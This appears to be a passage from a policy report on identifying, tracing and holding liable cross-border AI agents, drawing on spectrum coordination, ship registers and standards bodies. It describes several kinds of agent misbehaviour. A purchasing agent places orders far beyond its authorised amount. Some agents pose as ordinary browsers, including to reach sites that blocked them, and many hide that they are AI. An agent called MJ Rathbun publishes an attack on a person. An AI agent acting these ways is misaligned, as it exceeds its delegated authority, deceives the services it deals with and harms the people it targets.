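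A big advantage of open naming over the Chinese design is that the merchant knows whom to bill before shipping anything. A bad reputation also stays with the person responsible for the agent, who under the Chinese design can escape it by replacing a blocked agent with a new one.

An international identifier for companies already exists, called the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). Regulators introduced this 20-character code after the 2008 financial crisis to show who was on each side of a trade. Anyone can look up an LEI for free and find the organisation's legal name, registered address and number in its national company register. The record can also name the parent company, which would help if a US company ran its agent through an Irish subsidiary. The foundation behind the LEI also offers a digitally signed version that lets an organisation prove its identity online and say who may act for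 it. A company could use this version to vouch for its agents.

If SG-4821 pointed to an LEI, the merchant could find the Singapore company without asking a Singaporean official. However, only a few million organisations have an LEI, and many small firms that buy spare parts do not. Holders have to renew it every year, and many let it lapse.

A company's name is also of limited use if the company can't tell its own agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having separate identities, and another 45.6% run them on shared keys.

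The main objection to open naming is that services could connect a person's activities, a concern Flanagan raises about shared identifiers. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline doesn't need to know all of that. But if the agent gives the same name to the airline, a pharmacy and a recruiter, the three could combine their records.

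Hiding the name only partly solves the problem. In the Chinese design, an agent has the same address at every service, so services could still pool what they know about it. If the agent books appointments for one household, they may soon guess whose it is.

These risks are much smaller for companies, whose names are usually public anyway.

### Letting the user hold the proof

European Union member states must offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app in which people keep official credentials and choose which facts to show. No agency would need to keep a list of a user's agents, which makes the wallet attractive to people who worry more about the state having their information than about businesses having it.

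The designers of the Chinese system object that a wallet gives a court no built-in way to get its owner's name if the owner refuses to give it. They add that choosing what to disclose may be impractical for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. The second objection seems weaker, because a user could set a rule once and let the agent apply it. The first is serious, but only after something has gone wrong. Before shipping, the merchant can refuse credit to a buyer who won't give a name.

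The wallet doesn't fully protect privacy either. EU law forbids the issuer of a credential to track its use without permission, but in the current formats a credential carries the same signature each time its owner shows it, so the issuer could recognise a copy passed on by a shop. Giving each user a batch of single-use credentials would stop two shops from linking the same user's visits through the signature, but the issuer could still recognise every credential.

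Otsuka and colleagues note that the wallet was designed for citizens, not agents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate wallet for businesses, which would fit the spare parts case better.

### Requiring several parties to reveal a name

A buyer could also seal its name inside the order, so that the merchant holds it from the start but can't read it alone. Suppose the name is encrypted and any three of five key holders can open it. The usual method hides the key in a curve:

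y = s + ax + bx²

Here s is the key, and a and b are random numbers. Each holder gets one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and therefore s. With two points, every value of s remains possible. (Real systems use whole-number arithmetic with a large prime, and the holders can open a message together without rebuilding the key.)

This offers the best protection against abuse, because an official with an improper order would still need three holders to cooperate. The Chinese system's designers concede that it prevents abuse better than their own design, but say they didn't use it because it would have required rebuilding the ministry's national identity service.

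They also object that in practice the state would appoint all the key holders. That is a good argument against a purely national version, but the holders could be in Brazil, Ireland, Japan, Singapore and the United States. No single government could then force the holders to reveal a name, though even a legitimate trace would need cooperation from three countries.

Suppose each holder responds to a valid request 90% of the time, independently of the others. A trace, which needs three of the five holders, would then succeed about 99% of the time. If political disputes cut each holder's response rate to 50%, half of all traces would succeed. Sealing also doesn't prevent the use of front men, since the sealed name may be the student's.

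An international scheme could name companies openly, since there is little to hide, and seal the names of individuals. If the Brazilian firm didn't want its rivals to know what it buys, the order could name the US company and keep the Brazilian firm's name only in the US company's records.

### A trace request from Japan

Suppose the merchant is owed $20,000 and nobody volunteers information. No single law compels all three companies to answer. Otsuka and colleagues note that Japan's 2025 law on AI creates no binding obligations, so the merchant has to rely on ordinary law. Japan's law for unmasking anonymous senders covers only material sent to the public, so it would help someone an agent had defamed online more than a merchant who had received private orders.

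The merchant would start in Singapore, where it could sue the company or ask a court to make the company name its customer. Singapore's courts can order a company that became involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify who was responsible, but an order placed by mistake may not count as wrongdoing. A Japanese court could also ask Singapore for help, but the request would probably go through diplomats because Japan hasn't joined the 1970 Hague Evidence Convention, which gives courts a standard way to request evidence abroad in civil cases.

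Getting evidence is easier in the United States. Under Section 1782, a US law, someone involved in a foreign lawsuit, or seriously planning one, can ask a federal court to order a local company to provide evidence. Japanese claimants have often used it to get US internet companies to identify people who posted anonymously. The Irish servers may matter less than they seem to, because a US court can order a company to produce records it controls abroad, though judges have some discretion.

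Once the merchant knew the Brazilian firm's name, it could sue in Brazil, or sue in Japan and then ask Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to recognise the judgment. The firm might object that it had never dealt with the merchant, so the Japanese court had no jurisdiction over it.

The times in the table are rough estimates for a straightforward case.

| Country | What the merchant seeks | Rough time | Where the trace may stop |
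|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The name of the US company | Months | The court sees only an unpaid bill |
| United States | The name of the Brazilian firm | Weeks to months | The judge refuses, or the records are gone |
| Brazil | Payment | A year or more | The firm disputes jurisdiction or has no money |

Lawyers in three countries could easily cost more than $20,000. For a loss of this size, the trace would probably stop at the Singapore company, even if every court was willing to help.

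If the orders were part of a fraud, the police could use mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one country's authorities ask another's for evidence, mainly in criminal cases. Japan and the United States have had a treaty on this since 2006. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Under the Convention on Cybercrime, which both countries have joined, Japan could first ask the United States to have the company preserve its logs for at least 60 days.

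Faster routes exist mostly between governments that have agreed on them in advance. Since August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a service provider elsewhere in the EU to hand over electronic evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Japanese police can't use this procedure. The United States makes agreements that let foreign authorities send orders directly to US companies. By 2025 it had signed them with Britain and Australia, but not Japan.

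The trace has five links: from the orders to the instance, from the instance to the Singapore company, from there to the US company, from there to the Brazilian firm, and from the firm to a court that can make it pay. Suppose, for illustration, that each link holds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The whole trace then succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the two links that depend on another company's customer records each hold only 70% of the time, the figure falls to about 42%.

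The merchant could avoid tracing the whole chain by making the Singapore company pay. That company could then recover the money from the US company, which could bill the Brazilian firm. Each company would pursue only its own customer, whom it already knows and has a contract with. The merchant would not need to learn the Brazilian firm's name.

### Will recognition follow the rule of law?

The Chinese system's designers predict that refused trace requests will split the agent economy between countries with strong courts and countries without them. Nobody can test this directly yet because states have no agreements on recognising agent identities, but older forms of cooperation give some idea of what to expect.

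US law allows direct-access agreements only with governments that adequately protect privacy and civil liberties. China forbids companies from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval.

But cooperation doesn't always follow trust. Japan and China have had a treaty on criminal assistance since 2008, despite their very different courts. They can cooperate because the country receiving a request applies its own law and can refuse individual requests, for example if it considers the offence political. China has also joined the Hague Evidence Convention, while Japan has not. Countries also fail to cooperate for reasons unrelated to trust, such as never having made an agreement a priority.

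The prediction also combines two decisions that states can make separately: whether to accept another country's credentials and whether to answer its trace requests. Japan admits travellers on passports from many countries whose courts it might not trust with a sensitive request. Similarly, a Japanese merchant could accept a Chinese credential as proof that a verified person stands behind an agent, even if Japan refused to identify anyone at China's request.

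China's November rules encourage Chinese and foreign identity services to recognise each other's users, provided this is "secure and controllable". They also let foreign companies register directly, for example with papers from a notary or law firm in their own country. The Singapore company could therefore get a Chinese identity without an agreement between the two governments.

Countries seem likely to split over tracing agents, but a split of the whole agent economy seems much less likely, because a merchant that can't trace a buyer can still ask for payment in advance. The designers should say beforehand which countries they count as having a strong rule of law. Otherwise, almost any pattern of agreements could seem to confirm the prediction.

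### Why a named person may not have to pay

According to the same designers, a victim has a legal remedy only if the harmful act can be reliably traced to a definite legal person. They also admit that this person may not be the responsible one. Even a victim doesn't always need a name, though. If the Singapore company had left a deposit with a bank, the merchant could have collected from it without tracing anyone.

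A name isn't enough to establish responsibility. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), software made trades at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange. Everyone knew who the parties were, but the exchange had cancelled the trades and argued that they were a mistake, so Singapore's highest court considered what the programmer on the other side had known. It ruled against the exchange. A test based on the programmer's knowledge is hard to apply to an AI agent, because no programmer decides in advance how it will respond to each order.

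*Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal dismissed Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also describes a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Identifying the company does not establish its liability, which California still has to prove.

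The merchant would face similar arguments. The Brazilian firm had authorised $5,000 of spare parts, so a court might make it pay for only the first hundred orders. The US company, the Singapore company and the merchant would then dispute who should bear the remaining $15,000. The merchant might have to bear some of it, because a careful seller might have queried the orders long before the four-hundredth.

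New laws only partly settle such disputes. In 2024, a United Nations commission adopted a model law on automated contracts. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them. An optional clause protects that person from actions they could not reasonably have expected, if the other side should have realised this. But the model law has no force until a country enacts it, and the parties could still argue about which company was "using" the sub-agent. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but compensate people rather than businesses. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents.

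*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes to fill the gap by registering agents. Software would check a registered agent's actions, as it took them, against the contracts that define its authority. This check could have blocked the hundred-and-first order. Such a registration is more useful than a bare name, but countries would have to set up the registers and agree on how to write the contracts.

Registration would link an agent to an existing person or firm, whereas the "A-corp" in *How to Count AIs* might have no money. China's identity layer does less than either, because linking an agent is voluntary and the link doesn't determine who pays.

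For ordinary commercial losses, the most practical rule would be to make the nearest registered operator pay first, whoever was at fault. In the merchant's case this is the Singapore company, which chose to accept the work and can try to recover the money from its own customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, could discourage people from using agents if operators had no good way to manage or insure the risk. Capping liability at the value of the goods would make the risk easier to insure. Registries could then ask for proof of insurance before issuing an operator's number, as many countries do before registering a car.

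## Securing compliance, as spectrum coordination tries to

A registry can demand proof of insurance only if operators want its number. Governments have a similar problem with radio. The ITU's treaties require countries to keep their transmitters from interfering with each other, but the ITU can't fine a country or switch off a station. Most countries follow the rules most of the time because breaking them would disrupt their own services too. Countries that host AI agents have much less reason to be careful, because the harm may fall entirely abroad.

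### How countries share the spectrum

If two stations in the same area transmit on the same frequency, a receiver may be unable to separate them. Countries avoid this in four steps:

1. **Allocation.** Every three or four years, governments meet at a world radiocommunication conference. They revise a table that reserves each band, or range of frequencies, for uses such as broadcasting or aircraft navigation.
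2. **Licensing.** Each country's administration decides who may transmit on its territory, on which frequency and with how much power.
3. **Coordination.** Before starting up a station that could disturb another country's, the administration shares the technical details, often through the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau. Countries that expect trouble can object and negotiate changes.
4. **Recording.** The administration notifies the Bureau, which checks the details and enters them in the Master International Frequency Register.

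Spectrum coordination can be very precise. Every satellite link has some background noise, which engineers express as a temperature, T. Under one traditional test, a new satellite network must coordinate with an existing one if it would raise that noise by more than 6% (ΔT/T > 0.06). If T is 500 kelvin, the new network can add 20 kelvin (4%) without coordinating, but not 40 (8%). By contrast, nobody can calculate in advance how much trouble an AI purchasing agent will cause a merchant.

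Many radio stations don't need an entry in the ITU's frequency register. The ITU requires one when a station could cause harmful interference to another country's service, among other cases, so a taxi firm's radio in central Brazil would not normally need one. A similar exemption would cover few AI agents, because almost any agent with an internet connection can reach a merchant abroad.

Interference counts as harmful only if it endangers navigation or another safety service, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a radio service that follows the rules.

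An entry that conforms to the rules gives a station what the ITU calls international recognition, which means other administrations must take it into account when they assign their own frequencies. The Bureau can also record a station that doesn't conform, but only for information. That station must not cause harmful interference to stations that follow the rules and can't claim protection from them.

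These rights are valuable, and countries can lose them. In July 2026 the Radio Regulations Board, twelve elected specialists who handle cases that the Bureau can't settle, ordered the removal of a Chinese satellite network from the register. According to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026), China had not responded to a request for evidence that the network was still operating or to two reminders. At the same meeting the Board refused Australia more time to bring a late satellite into service. An agent's number brings no comparable right today, so its operator would lose little if a registry cancelled the number.

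The Board has also had to decide how to treat a country that doesn't reply. After Iran's replies stopped, the Bureau treated the country as objecting to every new filing that might affect it from 28 February 2026, so that other countries couldn't take its silence as consent. A scheme for agents would also need a default for missing replies. If a registry doesn't answer a merchant's query within a set time, the merchant should be free to treat the agent as unidentified.

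### Starlink in Iran

Iran bans Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, but people there use smuggled terminals, partly to get round censorship. Iran has complained to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), mainly about Norway, which registered the satellite system with the ITU. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board has been considering the complaint since March 2023, according to the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*.

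The rules divide the work. Iran has to try to find and shut down the terminals, while the registering country and the satellite operator have to cooperate as far as they can. Norway first replied that its operator could not practicably check the location of every terminal in the world. It later argued that no rule explicitly required it to make the operator act. The Board pointed out that Starlink could locate terminals and disable them remotely, and had recently done so with more than 2,500 in one area. (SpaceX had announced cutting off that many near suspected scam centres in Myanmar.)

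In March 2026 the Board found that Norway had not complied with its obligations, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend the system's frequencies for this. The United States, which registered related Starlink systems, said the Board was exceeding its mandate. In July Iran again asked for a suspension. Neither Norway nor the United States had replied to Iran's latest complaint, and the Board repeated its earlier requests. By October Iran had turned to ordinary diplomacy and summoned Norway's ambassador, as Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026) reports.

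After more than three years, Iran has a finding in its favour, a public web page about the case and a promise that the Board will report the problem to the 2027 conference, but the terminals still work. Many people will be glad, because disabling them would cut Iranians off from an internet that their government doesn't control. This is an argument against giving any international body a way to switch off AI agents. A government could use it to stop a fraud, but also to stop its citizens from using a foreign agent to read the news.

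### Jamming near the Baltic

Aircraft and ships around the Baltic have lost satellite positioning because of jamming, which drowns out a signal, and spoofing, which imitates it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania complained to the Board. The ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* shows how far they got:

- **Complaint.** They reported interference to aviation, shipping and, later, mobile phone networks. Some of them received no reply from Russia.
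- **Finding.** Measurements located the source on Russian territory. In 2025 the Board noted that Russia was causing the interference deliberately to protect its infrastructure, and said that a military conflict could not justify putting other countries' lives at risk.
- **Result.** The Board strongly urged Russia to stop. Russia and Lithuania held a meeting in March 2026, but in July Lithuania reported that the interference was continuing near Kaliningrad.

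Some complaints do succeed. Jordan and Egypt reported similar interference from Israel, and the Bureau brought the three countries together in July 2025. Israel promised to jam signals only in response to an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By the Board's next meeting, the complaints had stopped. The procedure helped because Israel was willing to compromise and needed to jam only occasionally.

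Governments take the rules more seriously when they are the victims of interference. In March 2026, Norway and ten other countries made a submission on satellite navigation, the ITU's *harmful interference to RNSS and satellite networks* (2026). Italy supported it, although Italian FM stations have disturbed neighbouring countries' broadcasts for years. In July the Board said it was deeply disappointed by Italy's lack of progress in stopping this interference.

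A country with a bad record might still lose influence. In November 2026 Russia failed to win a seat on the Board or on the ITU's Council. Diplomats had described Moscow's efforts to reduce its isolation over the war in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). The jamming may have lost Russia some votes, but the war alone could explain the result.

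### Why radio rules mostly work

Most coordination never becomes a dispute, and a simple game shows why. Suppose an interference-free frequency is worth 4 to each of two countries, A and B, and coordinating lowers a country's result by 1. If either country ignores the rules, interference cuts the frequency's value to 1 for both. The first number in each cell is A's result, and the second is B's.

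| Radio | B coordinates | B ignores the rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A coordinates** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A ignores the rules** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B coordinates, A does better by coordinating too, because it gets 3 instead of 1. If B ignores the rules, A does better by ignoring them too. So A should coordinate if it thinks the probability p that B will coordinate is greater than 1/3, because then 3p > 1. The ITU only has to give each country enough confidence that the other will coordinate, so it doesn't need to punish anyone. A public register and regular meetings help build that confidence.

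Jamming changes the payoffs if Russia gains an extra benefit J from confusing enemy drones. Ignoring the rules while its neighbours follow them is then worth 1 + J to Russia, which is more than 3 whenever J is more than 2, and the Board can't do much to reduce J. In the Starlink case, Norway's own radio services lose nothing if the terminals stay on because, as the Board noted, Iran's request concerned unauthorised terminals, not interference.

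Agents are closer to the Starlink case. Suppose each country's agent industry is worth 3 if both countries check their operators. A country that skips the checks attracts business worth 2 from the other country, and its badly run agents do harm worth 3, all of it abroad.

| Agents | B checks operators | B is lax |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A checks operators** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A is lax** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

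A now does better by being lax whatever B does, since 5 is more than 3 and 0 is more than −2. The same is true for B, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 3. The result is the same for any positive amounts of business and harm, as long as the harm falls abroad.

Suppose foreign services and banks respond by making a lax country's operators lose x. If x is more than 2, the country is worse off being lax, whatever the other country does. So the penalty has to exceed the business a lax country gains, but it doesn't have to exceed the harm the country causes. This is encouraging, because a country may gain only modest business from a scheme that does a lot of damage elsewhere.

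Countries also deal with each other repeatedly, so B could threaten to be lax forever if A is ever lax. If A values each year at a fraction d of the year before, checking operators is worth 3/(1 − d) to it, while being lax is worth 5 once and nothing afterwards. A prefers to check if d is at least 0.4. But B can carry out the threat only if it knows where the harmful agents came from. If the agents are anonymous, B may not know, and its own merchants can't tell it.

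### Weak ship registers

Ship registration shows what can happen when countries compete for business and much of the harm falls elsewhere. An open register lets a shipowner use the flag of a country with which it has no other connection. According to United Nations figures, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together had a little under half of the world's shipping capacity on their registers at the start of 2025. They earn fees from these ships, but an oil spill from one of them is likely to affect another country's coast.

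But open registers aren't necessarily lax. Ships registered in Liberia and the Marshall Islands do well in European port inspections. Their owners need to enter those ports, and a flag with a bad record would delay their ships and cost them money. In the game's terms, port inspectors have made x large enough.

Owners who can't meet the standards have gone elsewhere. As larger registers removed sanctioned tankers, some moved to smaller registers and others stopped using a real register. By the end of 2025 the International Maritime Organization's database listed more than 450 ships with false flags, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Most were tankers. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group in Finland, counted 113 ships that had flown a false flag while carrying Russian oil in the first nine months of 2025. When US forces seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela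 that December, Guyana said the ship had been flying the Guyanese flag without being registered there.

A ship also has an IMO number that stays with the hull for life, whatever its name or flag, but this doesn't stop fraud. In 2025 Bloomberg reported on a tanker that arrived off Malaysia from Venezuela under the identity of the *Varada Blessing*, a ship that breakers in Bangladesh had demolished in 2017. A port inspector can at least compare the hull with the old ship's plans, but there would be no hull to inspect if somebody reused the number of a closed agent operator.

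European port inspectors publish rankings of flags based on how often they detain each flag's ships. They choose which ships to inspect based on the flag's record, the ship's age and history, and its operating company's record. Merchants could treat agent registries similarly. An auditor could publish how often each registry answers valid trace requests, and a low score would give merchants a reason to check operators registered there more carefully.

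States can also use shipping rules to respond to breaches of radio rules. In January 2026, after years of interference with satellite navigation, the coastal states of the Baltic and North Sea, together with Iceland, promised to enforce maritime law more strictly. RNT Foundation's *GNSS Disruption “the Last Straw” for Baltic and North Sea Countries* (2026) suggests that this may also help persuade Russia to reduce its jamming. This could work because tankers carrying Russian oil pass those coasts, even though the states cannot reach the transmitters in Kaliningrad. Similarly, a country that refused every trace request might start answering them if its operators began to lose access to foreign payment systems.

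### Agents that don't say what they are

Nobody knows how many agents hide what they are, because the best disguised ones aren't counted, but product documents give some indication. The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, found no documentation that 21 of its 30 products disclose AI use by default. Only seven published fixed names and address ranges that a website could check, and about as many were set up to look like an ordinary person using a browser. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent did better than most because it signed its web requests.

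Traffic data show rapid growth but don't measure hidden agents either. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, estimated that AI bots made about one in 31 visits to its customers' sites in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of that year. The estimate covers only bots that TollBit could recognise, and many were collecting text rather than buying anything. Imperva, a security company, put automated traffic at 51% of all web traffic in 2024, but that includes search engines and simple scripts.

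Even specialists disagree about individual cases. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, accused the AI company Perplexity of posing as an ordinary browser to visit sites that had blocked its declared bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Each company had an interest in blaming the other, but a signature on each request would have settled at least part of the dispute.

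Without signatures, a service has to guess which visitors are agents, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a site has 3,100 visitors, of which 100 are agents, and its software detects 90% of the agents but wrongly flags 2% of the people. It will flag 90 agents and 60 people, so if the site blocks everyone it flags, 40% of the visitors it blocks will be human. A small shop might not be able to afford to lose those customers.

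### Who could make identification worthwhile

Several kinds of organisation could put unidentified agents at a disadvantage. The hardest agents to reach are those that people run privately on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In such cases, there may be no AI company that could suspend the user's account or record what the agent did.

| Lever | Who bears the cost of exclusion | Effect on private open-weight agents |
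|---|---|---|
| Access rules of large services | Small developers, and customers who prefer an outside agent | Some, if the service can recognise them |
| Payment networks | Buyers who can't verify an account, and merchants who lose their orders | Strong if the agent pays by card, none if it doesn't pay |
| Cloud hosts | Small or foreign customers who can't pass the checks | Strong on rented servers, none on a computer at home |
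| Insurers | Firms that can't get or afford cover | None, unless a customer asks for proof of insurance |
| Public procurement | Small suppliers, and taxpayers if prices rise | None, unless the operator wants public contracts |
| Law | Honest operators, who do the paperwork | Applies in principle, but somebody has to find the operator |

Large services can act fastest because they only need to change their terms, but they have their own interests. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that its Comet browser shopped on Amazon's site for customers while disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that a customer's agent should have the same access as the customer. A federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court soon put it on hold. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, but Amazon sells its own shopping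 assistant and could use the information to keep out competitors. Any access rule should therefore apply equally to a service's own agents and everyone else's.

A smaller merchant may have too little reason to exclude anyone. Suppose the Japanese merchant makes $10 on each $50 part if the buyer pays and loses $40 if the buyer doesn't. If a share q of unidentified orders goes unpaid, selling on credit is profitable as long as 10(1 − q) > 40q, or q < 20%. At 5%, the merchant earns an average of $7.50 an order and has no reason to turn anyone away. It also loses nothing if the same agents cause trouble for other people. So merchants acting alone will probably ask for identification too rarely, while large platforms with competing products may ask for more than they need.

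Payment networks have a better balance of incentives. They see fraud across many merchants, bear some of its cost, and lose fees whenever they block an honest buyer. They could require a registered operator behind each payment that an agent starts. The requirement would cover a private agent on an open-weight model as easily as a commercial one, because either would need a card that a bank had issued to a verified customer. But buyers could switch to another payment method. The requirement would mainly burden people and small firms in countries where banks often refuse them accounts, so the networks should accept more than one kind of proof.

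Cloud hosts could ask customers who run agents for an operator's number, and suspend those who ignore complaints. The US Department of Commerce proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, mainly because of cyberattacks. The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware that most people rent, which gives hosts some leverage over the people running them, but smaller models run on a good home computer. A host also can't respond to a complaint unless someone knows which host to contact.

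Insurers have a lot of influence in shipping because many ports turn away ships without valid insurance certificates. They are still deciding whether to cover AI agents. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If cover becomes available, insurers will want to know how many agents a firm runs and whether it can stop them, and a firm with poor records should pay more. Governments could create some of the demand for cover by buying only from suppliers with registered, insured agents. They should start with large contracts, so that small buyers, such as a village school buying a scheduling tool, don't have to check a supplier's delegation records.

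Law can add penalties and reach people who don't need any of these services, but existing AI disclosure rules are mostly meant to inform people. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to design AI systems so that people who deal directly with them know they are AI. That duty may not cover an agent that fills in the merchant's order form, because it may not be dealing with a person. A new law could require operators to identify their agents to services, at least when the agents place orders or sign contracts. It would mostly bind companies that already intend to comply, and enforcing it against anonymous individuals would be slow.

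Attaching benefits to registration, as the frequency register does, therefore makes more sense than relying on penalties for everyone who stays out. A country could cap liability only for registered operators. Merchants could offer them credit, and services could give them faster access.

These measures would probably change the incentives for a lax country with a commercial agent industry, because its companies need foreign customers and a way to get paid. They would do much less about one person with a home computer who wants neither. MJ Rathbun didn't buy anything from Shambaugh, so no bank or insurer had a reason to ask who was behind it. Services can still limit what any unidentified visitor does, for example by holding a new account's posts for review or capping its daily posts. Such limits don't stop an agent from publishing an attack somewhere else, as MJ Rathbun did.

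## Choosing the bodies that set the rules

Card networks and merchants can require a registered operator only if they agree on the format of an operator's number and whose registries to accept. Several kinds of body could settle this. They differ in who votes, how fast they work and whether anyone has to follow their decisions.

### A treaty or a Recommendation?

The ITU runs radio call signs under a treaty, the Radio Regulations. Its standards sector, ITU-T, is separate from its radio sector and publishes Recommendations, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. An ITU-T Recommendation on agent identity would therefore have much less legal force than the call sign rules. To give agent numbers the same force as call signs, governments would have to agree on a new treaty or extend an old one.

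Voluntary standards can still work well. The country codes in phone numbers, such as 65 for Singapore and 81 for Japan, come from an ITU-T Recommendation, and telephone companies use them because calls wouldn't connect otherwise. In 1988 the ITU also published X.509, the format of the certificates that now secure websites. IETF engineers later adapted it to the internet, and browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust.

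Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) is a less successful precedent. In the ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU-T's security group (Study Group 17), compares the work that agents require to the OSI model of four decades ago. The ITU and ISO developed a full set of network protocols for OSI, and several governments told their agencies to buy products that used them. Most networks ended up using the internet's protocols instead, largely because working software for them already existed. Engineers still use OSI's terms, such as its seven layers, but few use its protocols.

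### Who votes, and how long it takes

The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Forum | Who decides | Usual time | Legal force | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU treaty | Member states, one vote each | Several years | Binds states that accept it | Nearly universal for call signs |
| ITU-T Recommendation | States and member companies, but only states approve sensitive texts | One to four years | None by itself | Phone codes succeeded, OSI's protocols mostly failed |
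| IETF standard | Anyone, by rough consensus | Two to five years | None by itself | Most internet traffic depends on its standards |
| W3C standard | Member organisations, mainly companies | Two years or more | None by itself | Strong for web pages, weaker for digital identity |
| ISO/IEC standard | National standards bodies, one vote each | About three years | None by itself, though laws often refer to it | Shipping containers, bank cards, country codes |
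| Industry foundation | Project maintainers, with paying members on the board | Months | None by itself | MCP and A2A spread quickly |
| National standard | One government | Months to years | Can be compulsory at home | Depends on the size of the market |

ITU-T has a quick approval route for purely technical texts and a slower one for texts that could affect regulation or policy. On the slower route, the ITU consults governments for at least three months, and the text then passes only if no government at the meeting opposes it. If 42 governments attended and each independently had a 2% chance of objecting, the text would fail about 57% of the time. In practice, negotiators usually settle objections beforehand. In June 2026, ITU-T Study Group 17 approved ten texts on the slower route and failed to approve one, on digital watermarking, according to its *Executive Summary* (2026).

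The IETF has no membership and takes no formal votes, so no government can veto its work. But attending its three meetings a year costs thousands of dollars, and most regular participants work for technology companies. Neither the Japanese merchant nor the Brazilian firm is likely to send anyone to any of these forums. This is a weakness in all of them, because the people who build agents have less to lose from an untraceable order than the people who receive it.

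ISO/IEC standards gain some legal weight from a World Trade Organization agreement that requires governments to base technical rules for products on international standards where suitable ones exist. It is unclear how far the agreement covers software agents, but where it does, a country that plans to make its own identity code compulsory has a good reason to get the design accepted as an international standard first.

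### Twenty-five work items at the ITU

After its June 2026 meeting, ITU-T Study Group 17 had 25 work items on agents, including 17 added there, according to its *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). None was a finished standard. The most advanced, on security requirements for AI systems in general, had only reached the stage at which the ITU starts consulting governments.

Six of the items belong to the identity team. For example, one report will analyse what telephone companies would need to identify agents and track delegation between them. A seventh item, from the AI security team, proposes an "accountability manifest" that links an agent's identity to the purpose its operator declares. If the Singapore company had declared that its agent placed at most twenty orders an hour, the merchant's software could have detected the breach within the first half-hour.

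The most useful item for tracing may be a "canonical" data model for agent identity. It would define the facts an agent's record can contain and how they relate, including how the record links an agent to its controller and its model. Without such a model, Singapore's registry could use "operator" for the company that runs the software while the US registry used it for the paying customer, and the merchant would bill the wrong party. The ITU's *Canonical agentic AI identity data model* (2026) lists a due date of June 2027, a medium priority and one supporting member, Canada. The text also has to go through the slower approval route.

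Asian countries write most of the contributions. Of the 221 submitted to the June meeting, South Korea accounted for 78.3 and China for 72.6, together about 68%, with joint contributions counted as fractions. The United Kingdom accounted for 18.5 and the United States for 1. Many contributions concerned other subjects, such as cars, quantum encryption and the authentication of livestock, so the figures don't show who leads on agents. But Chinese companies are clearly active in that area too. In August, China Unicom submitted a revised base text on agents' data, and China Telecom and ZTE submitted one on autonomous agents, according to an ITU list of documents.

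Other parts of the ITU are also working on agents. Management Company Elixir's *Proposed reply to SG21 liaison statement on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.93* (2026) concerns Study Group 21's Recommendation on agent interoperability. In April, ITU-T Study Group 11's *LS on the initiation of new Technical Report QSTR.ACC* (2026) announced a report on signalling between agents. The ITU therefore has to coordinate its own groups as well as work with other organisations.

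### The Focus Group on Trust and Identity

On 9 July 2026 the ITU launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. Focus groups do preparatory work for standards but can't issue Recommendations. This one reports to Study Group 17, and its co-chairs are Debora Comparin of the French company Thales and Amir Banifatemi, according to the ITU (2026). Study Group 17 had also named a vice-chair from Huawei in June. Anyone from an ITU member country can join the focus group for free, which makes it much more open than Study Group 17.

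The ITU group's terms of reference exclude agent protocols, AI governance and digital ID, which they treat as a national matter. The group can still do useful work. It is to study terminology, trust frameworks and agent discovery, and one suggested project would let countries accept each other's identity data while keeping their own systems. Another would examine delegation in payments, including the schemes from Visa and Mastercard. These topics are closely related to the merchant's problems. The exclusions should also make agreement easier, since governments would probably disagree about who must carry an identity and what it must contain.

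The Secure Identity Alliance's *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026) cites a "very strong and broad consensus" behind the group, with 42 member states and 400 participants from 54 countries. The Alliance, an association of identity companies, supports the group. Its figures nearly match the attendance at Study Group 17's whole June meeting, where 410 people from 54 countries discussed dozens of subjects, so they are weak evidence of support for this particular project.

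The Alliance's notice set the group's first meeting for 30 November and 1 December at UNESCO in Paris, with the French interior ministry as host. Any decisions the group took were still unconfirmed in early December. The second meeting is due in Geneva on 19 January 2027.

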